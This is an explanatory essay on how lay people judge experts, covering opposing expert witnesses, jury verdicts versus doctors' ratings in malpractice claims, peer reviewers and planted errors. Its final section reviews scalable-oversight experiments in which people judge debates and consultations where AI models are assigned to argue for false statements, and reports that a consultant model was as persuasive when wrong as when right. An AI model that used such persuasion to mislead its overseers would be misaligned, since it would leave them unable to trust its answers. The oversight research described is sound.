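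Hans recounts an asbestos trial in which the workers' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every worker would become as ill as the sickest one. In fact the disease varies a good deal from person to person, but the defence had not called a witness to say so.

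## What happens when jurors hear opposing experts

A second expert could have corrected the jury's mistake in the asbestos trial. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named contrary evidence as one of the safeguards against bad science that a judge admits. If that safeguard works, jurors don't have to find a flaw themselves, because an opposing expert will explain it to them.

### The argument for competition

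In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made a formal case for competition, arguing that even an unsophisticated judge will reach a fully informed decision if the two sides' interests are sufficiently opposed (summarised in Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009, *Competition in the Courtroom*).

Suppose a judge has to decide how much a company owes an injured worker. One set of documents proves losses of £100,000, and another proves that the company did not cause £40,000 of them, so the right award is £60,000. The judge believes every document she sees and never wonders what is missing. If only the worker's expert testifies, he shows her the first set and she awards £100,000. If the company's expert also testifies, he shows her the second set because it saves his client £40,000. She then only has to subtract that amount to reach the right award.

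The same reasoning applies to any wrong decision the judge might reach from partial evidence. If d* is the decision she would make with all the evidence, the argument requires that

for every other decision d, at least one side prefers d* to d and can prove the missing facts

If at least one party prefers the decision that full information would produce, that party will speak up, so the judge never settles on a different one. According to *Paul Milgrom*, an encyclopedia article, this also requires that the parties be equally informed and that there be verifiable evidence on both sides.

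Each condition can fail. If nobody can check what the experts say, the company's expert can claim that the worker lost nothing, and the judge has to choose between £100,000 and zero. If the company has found documents for only £15,000 of the £40,000, the award will be £85,000. And if both experts use a method that is less reliable than their profession admits, neither may want to mention it, in which case competition between them doesn't correct a bias shared by the whole profession.

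How well real testimony meets these conditions depends partly on what lawyers ask experts to do. In *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence*, Diamond and Lempert (2025) review a pre-*Daubert* survey of 85 expert witnesses. Among the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that lawyers manipulate their experts to strengthen favourable testimony and weaken the rest, and 57 per cent agreed that lawyers urge them to be less tentative. Only 22 per cent agreed that lawyers try to get them to say things with no scientific basis.

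The argument still holds when testimony is one-sided, since the other side can supply what is missing. False confidence is harder to correct, because no document shows how sure an expert ought to be. Diamond and Lempert also describe an unrepresentative survey of 42 economists who work on competition law. Two-thirds said experts at least sometimes made arguments too far from the mainstream to count as serious economics.

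### Doubt about both experts

In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice a flawed study. Members of the public read about a trial in which a defence expert relied on either good or poor research. One group read no reply, a second read standard opposing testimony from a prosecution expert, and a third read testimony from a prosecution expert who addressed the defence expert's methods.

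Hans reports that people could tell good research from poor to some extent, but that hearing an opposing expert did not make them any better at it. If the safeguard had worked, the criticism of methods would have damaged the poor research more than the good. Instead, the opposing expert made people more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. They also voted guilty more often when the prosecution had an expert, whatever that expert talked about and however good the defence research was.

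Jurors who doubt both experts equally can still put one side at a disadvantage, because a defendant whose case rests on an expert loses more than a prosecutor who has other evidence. That may be why guilty verdicts increased. A doctor before a disciplinary tribunal could be at the same disadvantage if the only support for a sound but unusual treatment came from an expert.

Levett found much the same in three studies with different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She concluded in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005) that opposing experts, as courts now use them, do not work as a safeguard. She also tried several improvements, but they needed more testing before anyone could recommend them.

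### How settled science comes to look contested

Kovera's later work with Levett suggests why jurors became generally doubtful. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, she explains that jurors who heard an opposing expert began to question whether scientists generally accepted the research, so they doubted both experts' testimony.

If courts picked experts at random, a disagreement between two of them would be good evidence of a real controversy. Suppose 99 per cent of the scientists in a field accept a finding. Two scientists picked at random would disagree about it only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if the field were evenly split. But lawyers look for an expert who supports their client, and in a large field they can usually find one. The jury then hears one expert on each side, whether the field is split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1.

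Jurors who come away uncertain are sometimes right, because the science itself is uncertain. In trials over the weedkiller Roundup, experts have disagreed sharply about whether it causes the cancer non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Some juries have found for the people who became ill and others for the manufacturer. Hans quotes a judge in one of these trials who thought there was credible evidence on both sides.

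Jurors may also settle a disagreement between experts by siding with the one they already agree with. In an experiment that Hans describes, people read one study that found the death penalty deters crime and another that found it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty thought the first study was more convincing, opponents preferred the second, and the two groups ended up further apart than before.

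Kovera mentions one exception to these discouraging results. In a 2015 experiment, an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through a study's flaws and show how they invalidated its conclusions, which mock jurors often fail to see for themselves. This helped jurors judge the research. However, an expert could present an imaginary flaw just as clearly, so demonstrations are safe only if jurors can tell real flaws from imaginary ones.

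### Paying experts to mislead

Boudreau and McCubbins avoided the problem of not knowing the right verdict by giving participants maths questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each question had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Participants earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

Before each problem, the researchers picked two other participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every person who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every person who didn't. The other expert's payoffs were reversed, and both could lie. Everyone knew that one expert wanted to help and the other to mislead them, but not which was which.

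In other versions, experts who lied paid a penalty, or the researchers checked the experts' statements and replaced false ones with the truth. In another, the experts exchanged reasons over three rounds, much like debate between AI systems, and the participants read a transcript. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents.

| Condition | People with lower maths scores | People with higher maths scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
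|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposed experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Opposed experts who exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Opposed experts, $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Opposed experts, $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Opposed experts, every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one of them exceeds the 50-cent maximum. Someone who answers every problem and earns an average of 7 cents gets 57 per cent right, and someone who earns an average of 27 cents gets 77 per cent right.

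Competition alone did not help people with lower scores. When one expert said "a" and the other said "b", they could not tell who was lying unless they could solve the problem themselves, in which case they didn't need an expert. The experiment did not include the verifiable evidence that Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires. Earnings on hard problems did rise from 2 cents to 13, perhaps because the experts sometimes agreed. Boudreau and McCubbins had found earlier that people did better when both experts told the truth, because people tended to believe an answer that both experts gave.

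Exchanging reasons raised earnings from 25 cents to 45 on easy problems, which most people could solve without experts, but barely changed them on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult for most people to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The result is a poor sign for lay overseers, who need the most help with questions they could not answer alone.

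People with lower scores and people with higher scores both earned more when they could read the experts' reasons, but the results don't show that the gap between them closed. The gap was 7 cents, the same as with no experts, and 11 cents in another version where experts had to pay to give reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. It was not significant because the estimates were less precise than those for the group without experts.

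A penalty of $1 worked almost as well as one of $15, even though an expert who fooled all 11 participants would earn $5.50. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answer and could punish every lie. Courts rarely know whether an expert's opinion is wrong, let alone whether the expert is lying.

Less reliable checks gave erratic results. When the researchers checked the statements only half the time, participants lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems, but they gained 43 cents when experts also had to pay $1 if caught lying. A swing this large suggests that some of these estimates are very noisy. The participants were also not typical jurors, since even the lower-scoring group included people who had scored higher than 87 per cent of test-takers.

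### Rebutting fingerprint evidence

Opposing experts look much more effective in studies of forensic evidence. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) presented a mock robbery trial to 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. In most versions, a prosecution expert testified that the defendant's fingerprints matched a print from the crime. Some participants also heard one of three defence experts. The first explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and carries a risk of error. The second said the print was too poor to compare, and the third said it could not be the defendant's.

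CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a research summary from a US centre for forensic statistics, gives the results. The last three columns show how likely participants thought the defendant was to have committed the robbery, grouped by which jury mistake they considered worse.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict | False conviction worse | Both equally bad | False acquittal worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
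| None | 24% | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| With defence expert on risk of error | 58% | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| With defence expert who found print too poor | 38% | 55% | 54% | 69% |
| With defence expert who excluded defendant | 32% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The general warning about errors removed about a third of that increase, and the expert who excluded the defendant as the source of the print removed 85 per cent of it. If jurors had fully believed this last expert, the conviction rate should have fallen below 24 per cent, because they would have concluded that the print was somebody else's. Instead, they treated the two experts as roughly cancelling each other out.

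Jurors should treat opposing experts as evenly matched only if both are equally likely to be correct. Mitchell and Garrett varied the defence's reply but not the quality of the prosecution's evidence, so their experiment can't show whether a rebuttal would weaken a clear and accurate match less. Levett and Kovera did vary the quality of the evidence, and their opposing expert weakened the effect of good and poor research alike. The effect of a rebuttal may therefore depend very little on the quality of the evidence it challenges.

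A rebuttal that only lowers jurors' trust in the evidence can still improve verdicts if they start out trusting it too much. CSAFE notes that the public typically considers fingerprint testimony infallible, which it isn't. If jurors already had a realistic view, the same loss of trust would make verdicts worse.

Jurors' values also influenced how they responded to the defence expert. After the expert said the print was too poor to compare, those who most feared acquitting a guilty person still put the chance of guilt at 69 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the others. The gap was much smaller when the expert said the print could not be the defendant's.

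### Experts from outside the field

Both case-specific rebuttals came from experts who had compared the prints themselves. Someone who compares prints for a living may not want to attack the method, so a defendant might do better with a research scientist. Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich studied such "methods experts" in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, which covers cases where an examiner links fired ammunition to a particular gun. According to Hans, testimony about research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the effect of the prosecution's evidence. General criticism of a method can therefore weaken the evidence based on it, although it had only a modest effect on fingerprint evidence.

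Doubt about expert evidence may be easier to create than to remove. *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) found that people became less certain about firearms evidence after a lawyer cross-examined the expert about criticism of the field. Their certainty did not recover when the other side's lawyer pointed out that courts routinely admit such evidence. They may have been right to ignore this reply, since judges often admit evidence without being able to tell whether it is sound. A better answer to the criticism might have restored their certainty.

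CSAFE suggests that a rebuttal expert is more reliable than cross-examination alone, which has had mixed results with forensic experts. Lawyers can also make a rebuttal more useful. Jurors did not end up doubting both sides equally when Salerno and colleagues combined opposing testimony with a lawyer's questions about the weaker expert's study and a discussion among jurors.

### Experts who testify together

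In Australia, courts often have opposing experts give evidence together, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Butt describes the procedure in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States*. The experts first meet without the judge and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. If they still need to testify, they do so side by side. The judge leads the discussion and asks questions, and the experts can correct each other.

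The joint report could reduce the false impression of controversy, because it shows the court what the experts don't dispute. But it covers only two experts' views, and both views may be unusual. The method has also rarely been used with juries. The Civil Jury Project (2016), a research centre at New York University, says Australia does not use it in jury trials and American courts have tried it only a few times.

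Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, tested joint testimony by opposing experts on 150 people from a jury pool, using a case in which the defendant pleaded insanity. Joint testimony made the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible, but it did not improve participants' understanding of the evidence or change their verdicts. Participants' existing views of the insanity defence affected their understanding, their opinion of the experts and their verdicts.

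Testifying together might still help if it made the experts less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced doctoral students assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible. They classified them by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to testify in the usual way, testify together or work for the court. On average, experts on the prosecution side rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than those on the defence side did. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen defence expert about nine times in ten.

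Joint testimony did not reduce this gap, and the experts' views did not move closer together as the case went on. Only 48 of the original 93 participants reached the testimony stage, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. But the gap existed from the start, so changing how experts are chosen might reduce it more than changing how they testify.

### Experts appointed by the court

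A court can appoint its own expert, who works for neither side. If it picked one at random from a field where 99 per cent of scientists agree, the jury would hear the majority view 99 times out of 100. In an evenly divided field, however, the jury would hear one side as though the question were settled. A neutral expert can also make a mistake, and jurors who hear no other expert are unlikely to notice it.

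Appointing experts neutrally doesn't remove their leanings either. Perillo and colleagues found that experts' judgements followed their initial attitudes however they gave evidence. In the insanity case that Krauss and colleagues used, verdicts were no different when the court had appointed the experts.

A court would deal more directly with false controversy if it asked its own expert to describe the range of opinion in the field as well as give a personal view. The two sides could still call their own experts to look for mistakes. This would cost more, but jurors would learn how many others agree with each of the opposing experts, which they can't learn from those two experts alone.

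## How lay verdicts compare with experts' own ratings

If lay people did not judge professionals, other professionals would have to, and they also disagree and make mistakes. Lay judgement should therefore be compared with expert judgement, not with perfection. Medical malpractice claims allow this comparison, because researchers can ask doctors to rate the care and then compare those ratings with who won.

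### Doctors' ratings of 1,452 claims

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. A doctor reviewed each file, taking 1.6 hours on average, and rated the evidence that an error had harmed the patient on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as errors.

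| Doctor's rating of the evidence of error | Claims that ended in a payment |
|---|---|
| 1: little or none | 19% |
| 2: slight to modest | 32% |
| 3: close call, probably no error | 52% |
| 4: close call, probably an error | 61% |
| 5: moderate to strong | 72% |
| 6: virtually certain | 84% |

Overall, 73 per cent of outcomes matched the doctor's rating, meaning that patients received money if the doctor had found an error and nothing if not. In 16 per cent of claims, the patient received nothing despite an error. In about 10 per cent, the patient received money without an error, and these payments were smaller on average than those for claims with an error ($313,205 against $521,560).

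But trials decided only 15 per cent of the claims. In the others, the two sides settled or the patient got nothing. Insurers and patients' lawyers get independent evaluations of a claim before they negotiate, so a settlement already reflects some expert opinion (Peters, *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements*, 2007). Trials are a better test of lay judgement, since juries decided 96 per cent of the malpractice trials in a national sample (Vidmar, *Medical Liability*, testimony to a US Senate committee, 2006).

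| How the claim ended | Paid when the doctor found an error | Paid when the doctor found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Out of court | 77% of 798 | 34% of 398 |
| Trial verdict | 43% of 91 | 9% of 117 |

If the doctors' ratings were correct, juries found against the doctor in 43 per cent of the claims that involved an error (the hit rate) and 9 per cent of those that did not (the false alarm rate). They still separated the two kinds of claim about as well as the negotiators did, since the odds of payment were about seven times as high both at trial and out of court when the reviewing doctor had found an error. The juries may simply have wanted stronger proof before they made a doctor pay.

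### Weak, borderline and strong claims

Peters reviewed more than a dozen studies of malpractice settlements, and in *Doctors & Juries* (2007) he covered three decades of research on juries. The table combines his settlement figures with the jury figures in the ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*.

| Doctors' view of the evidence of negligence | Claims settled with a payment | Jury trials the patient won |
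|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Borderline | 40–65% | 20–30% |
| Strong | 85–90% | 50% |

Juries agreed with the doctors on most weak claims but on only half of the strong ones. The juries' mistakes, if they were mistakes, mostly favoured doctors, contrary to what many doctors believe.

Taragin and colleagues (1992), one of the studies behind these figures, used ratings that a New Jersey insurer had obtained from doctors for its own purposes. Vidmar explains that the ratings were confidential and patients could not use them at trial, so they could not have influenced the jury. Patients won 21 per cent of the cases the doctors had rated defensible, 30 per cent of the unclear ones and 42 per cent of the indefensible ones, according to Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*. Verdicts on negligence were also unrelated to how badly the patient was hurt, which is evidence against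 the theory that juries decide out of sympathy.

The rise from 21 to 42 per cent is still modest, so someone who knew only the jury's verdict would not have learned much about how the doctors had rated the care.

In a 1996 study from the Harvard project on New York hospitals, the strength of a claim made no difference to whether it ended in a payment. Peters attributes this result to the study's small sample and its method of sorting claims. When two reviewers disagreed about whether a doctor had been negligent, the researchers put the claim in the "not negligent" group, so any payment on it counted as a payment on a weak claim.

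LiveScience's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases* gives several possible reasons for the juries' leniency. Peters suggests that jurors take the burden of proof seriously, or that doctors hire more persuasive experts than patients do. Vidmar thinks jurors trust doctors in general because they trust their own. If better experts are the reason, competition between experts may favor the side that can spend more on them.

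### Which claims reach a jury

The claims that juries hear are unusual. Vidmar cites research showing that lawyers who are paid only if they win may turn down nine in ten ordinary cases, and possibly a higher share of malpractice cases. Many of the claims they do bring end early. Wong, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15*, examined 6,779 closed claims and found that patients dropped or courts dismissed 65.9 per cent of them, and another 22.8 per cent settled. *Sued doctors usually win jury verdicts* (2012) reports that about five in 100 litigated claims reach a jury verdict.

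This filtering can make juries look worse than they are. Suppose doctors rate 100 claims as strong, but 20 have a weakness that the rating missed, such as a nurse whose evidence contradicts the patient's. The insurer settles the 80 sound claims and fights the other 20. If juries find for the defendant in 12 of these, they will seem to have got 60 per cent of the strong claims they heard wrong, even if all 12 verdicts were right. Nobody knows how juries would have decided the claims that settled.

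### Judges and juries in the same trials

A judge who presides over a jury trial hears the same evidence as the jury, so their verdicts can be compared more directly. For their classic study, Kalven and Zeisel asked 555 American judges in the 1950s how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials, and found that judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of them. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated the exercise in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, using 318 serious criminal trials in four places. The judges recorded their own verdicts before the jury returned. Judge and jury agreed in 75 per cent of trials, counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

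| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 13% | 6% |
| Judge would have convicted | 19% | 62% |

Some of this agreement would occur even if the judge and jury had decided at random, because both convict most defendants. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

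The judges would have convicted 81 per cent of defendants, and the juries convicted 68 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would convict in 0.81 × 0.68 = 55 per cent of trials and both would acquit in 0.19 × 0.32 = 6 per cent, so they would agree in 61 per cent by chance. They actually agreed in 75 per cent. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.75 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.36. On a common scale, used in *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation*, 0.36 is only "fair". Kalven and Zeisel's figures give 0.43, which is "moderate".

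Most of the disagreement seems to concern how much proof is enough. Judges rated the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. At a rating of 4, they would have convicted 65 per cent of defendants, while juries convicted about half. At 5, the figures were over 90 per cent and nearly 80 per cent. Both groups convicted more often when the evidence was stronger, but juries required more proof. Such a difference lowers kappa even when judges and juries understand the evidence equally well.

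To test whether disagreement rises in complicated cases, Eisenberg and colleagues had both judges and jurors rate how complex the evidence was.

| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, by the judge's rating | Agreement, by the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% of 172 trials | 84% of 45 trials |
| Medium | 81% of 104 trials | 75% of 214 trials |
| High | 54% of 13 trials | 81% of 16 trials |

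Agreement did not fall steadily as complexity rose. The study is good evidence that ordinary complexity does little harm. The 54 per cent figure could be a warning, but it comes from only 13 trials, so the study is very weak evidence about the hardest cases, which matter most for the oversight of experts. Agreement also varied from 64 per cent in Washington, DC, to 89 per cent in the Phoenix area, far more than it varied between cases of low and medium complexity.

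The judges' verdicts in the study had no consequences, and some judges might have hesitated to convict if a defendant had really faced prison.

Very high agreement can be a bad sign if one side is following the other. *Medical Liability* reviewed a year of malpractice judgments by the civil court in Rome and found that judges fully accepted the court-appointed expert's conclusions in 241 of 260 cases. The experts may nearly always have been right, but judges who always deferred to them would have agreed about as often.

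### How far doctors agree with one another

Studdert and colleagues had a second doctor review about a tenth of the malpractice files without knowing what the first had decided. The kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.63 overall, 0.80 for surgery, and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses, where a doctor has to judge what a colleague should have suspected at the time.

Kappa between the doctor's rating and the final legal outcome, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.44 for all claims and 0.35 for trial verdicts alone. Legal outcomes matched the doctor's rating less closely than a second doctor's rating did, but about as closely as two doctors agreed on diagnosis. The kappa of 0.63 between two doctors rests on 148 pairs of reviews and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.74, so the true difference could be small.

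The reviewing doctors could also see in the file whether the patient had received money. Studdert and colleagues told them to ignore this, but knowing that an insurer paid may make it easier to believe that a doctor made a mistake. That would make the outcomes look more accurate than they were, and could also make the two reviewers agree more often.

Experts often disagree in other settings too. Peters cites research by Shari Diamond in which doctors diagnosing physical illness disagreed 23 to 34 per cent of the time, and scientists reviewing one another's work 25 per cent of the time. *Medical Malpractice & The American Jury*, a review of a book by Vidmar, mentions a hospital where, in over 30 per cent of cases, the hospital's own experts could not agree whether there had been malpractice.

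Peters argues that settlements compare well with this, because only 10 to 20 per cent of outcomes in weak and strong cases differ from the doctors' view. This comparison is too favourable because it omits the borderline claims, where most disagreement should occur. The 27 per cent mismatch across all of Studdert and colleagues' claims is a fairer figure to compare with Diamond's. It falls within the same range, but the juries' 50 per cent mismatch on strong claims does not.

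When a jury and a doctor disagree, the doctor may be the one who is wrong. Peters describes a study in which doctors read about treatment that a panel of senior physicians had judged clearly negligent, and only 30 per cent said the patient should receive compensation. The same reluctance to find against a colleague may help explain why medical boards are lenient. This reluctance is less obvious in Studdert and colleagues' study, where reviewers found errors in 63 per cent of the injuries. But those reviewers only had to decide whether there had been an error, and it may be easier to say that a colleague made an error than that the colleague was negligent.

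Agreement alone can't show how accurate either side is. If a jury and a doctor are each right with probabilities j and d, and their mistakes are independent, then:

chance that they agree = j × d + (1 − j) × (1 − d)

If the doctor and the jury are each right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree in about 75 per cent of cases. They would also agree in 75 per cent if the doctor were always right and the jury were right three times in four, or the other way round. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both could be less accurate than any of these figures.

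### Errors planted in scientific papers

To measure experts' accuracy directly, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, created such cases by putting mistakes into three medical papers. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, to one of two kinds of training or to none, then sent them the papers.

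Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found an average of 2.6 to 3 of the major errors, so the typical reviewer missed about two-thirds of them. A journal trusted these reviewers to check other scientists' work, and they could read the whole paper, whereas a juror usually hears only what the witnesses choose to describe.

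A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejecting a paper without listing the other eight, so the number of flaws listed may understate how well reviewers protect a journal. A low count is more worrying for a disciplinary body that asks a single expert to identify everything wrong with a colleague's treatment of a patient.

A second or third expert should help if they notice different errors. If each independently finds 30 per cent of the errors, two will find 51 per cent between them and three will find 66 per cent. The gain is smaller if some errors are hard for everyone to find, which is probably the case when reviewers have had similar training.

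Teaching reviewers what to look for had a limited effect. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, involving 616 reviewers, and found no improvement in the quality of their reports. Results varied considerably between the trials, so a modest benefit remains possible.

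Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was reasonable given that the papers were full of planted errors. They found more of those errors, which suggests that their sensitivity had improved, at least for a while. But the reviewers saw no sound papers, so the trial could not measure false alarms.

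## Experiments in which people judge AI systems that know more

The trial with BMJ reviewers could measure what they missed because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Tests of scalable oversight work similarly. Researchers pick questions whose answers they know, find a judge who doesn't know them, and let the judge hear from an AI system that may be arguing for the wrong answer.

### Testing a judge who knows less

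Researchers want oversight methods that will work on AI systems more capable than any human, but nobody could tell whether a person's judgments of such a system were right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. It uses an AI system that knows more about a subject than a layperson but less than an expert, who can mark the layperson's final answer.

The layperson may know less than the AI system because the subject is unfamiliar or because only the AI system has read a particular text. Many experiments replace the layperson with a weaker AI model, which can judge thousands of cases cheaply.

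Most of the questions have two possible answers, so a judge who guesses, or who distrusts every argument equally, will be right about half the time. To score above 50 per cent, a judge needs some ability to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones, or some earlier knowledge of the subject.

### Debate and consultancy step by step

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement to defend and another copy a false one. Both wrote an opening argument at the same time. In the second and third rounds, each could read the earlier arguments and answer them in no more than 100 words a turn. The judge then read the whole exchange and chose between the two statements.

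In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for research into them and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. The debater defending the true statement pointed to Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but one who doesn't has to work out which debater is making things up.

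In consultancy, the judge hears from only one copy of the model and can question it between rounds. The researchers assign the model the true answer half the time and the false answer otherwise, so a judge who always believed the model would score 50 per cent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the model must sometimes defend an answer it would not have chosen. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer.

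Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that earns rewards for winning debates should learn to argue for the truth, even before a judge who could not have found the truth alone. People who defend the use of opposing experts in court have a similar hope.

### Early results and the hidden text

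In the first experiments, by Irving and his colleagues, debaters revealed information about images to help a limited judge classify them. Tests with people soon followed. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators knew little about the subject (*Writeup*). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text.

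Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the errors in consultancies with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy using science-fiction stories. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and human judges did better than AI judges. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

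*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A judge can rely on a genuine quotation that a debater produces, but an AI system that knows more because it reasons better may have no quotation to offer.

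### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, instead of hiding a text from participants. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic. The 507 participants, recruited online, promised not to look anything up. Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate or consultancy.

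| | Debate | Debate, then a related question | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 50.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 57 | 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one, while four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who started with the wrong answer changed to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer changed to the wrong one. The consultant was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, and it raised people's confidence more than the debates did.

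The people who saw debates had started with unusually low scores, which left more room to improve. They finished about nine points above the consultancy group, but in groups this small that difference could easily be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that people changed their minds mostly in the right direction.

The second group answered a question that the debate had not covered directly. After a debate about the supersonic ban, for example, they might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Their score of 58.4 per cent was almost the same as the first group's, but it was not significantly better than guessing.

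Debate most helped people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy among the others rose from 62 to 70 per cent.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. The questions were also simple in structure, so a judge only needed to learn a fact, not follow a long chain of reasoning.

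### How far 57.6 per cent is from reliable detection

A score of 57.6 per cent means that 53 of 92 people chose the true statement and 39 chose the false one. If everyone had guessed, about 46 would have chosen the true one. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 68 per cent, so the final score alone does not rule out guessing.

Confidence helped somewhat to identify the better judgements. Carro and colleagues pooled people who only read a debate with people who read one and then discussed it. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the total. An overseer who acted only on those judgements would leave most cases undecided and still get a quarter of the decided ones wrong.

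A judge this weak could still be useful in training a model if its mistakes are random, because a small advantage adds up over many thousands of judgements. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn that pattern instead of learning to answer correctly.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' verdicts should cancel out some of their random mistakes. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, so the members of a group never met.

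| Method | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting gave the best result in the study, though it was right in only two more groups than a simple majority (47 against 45). If judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

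p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time, this gives 61 per cent, close to the result for simple majorities. By the same reasoning, it would take about 115 judges to reach 95 per cent. Both figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they have all read the same misleading argument.

In another part of the study, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 per cent before it and 62 per cent after. Mock jurors had learned more from discussion when a lawyer had pointed out the flaws in a study, but these groups had no such help. Discussion with two AI models that took opposite sides raised accuracy from 54 to 57 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

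### Judges who already have an opinion

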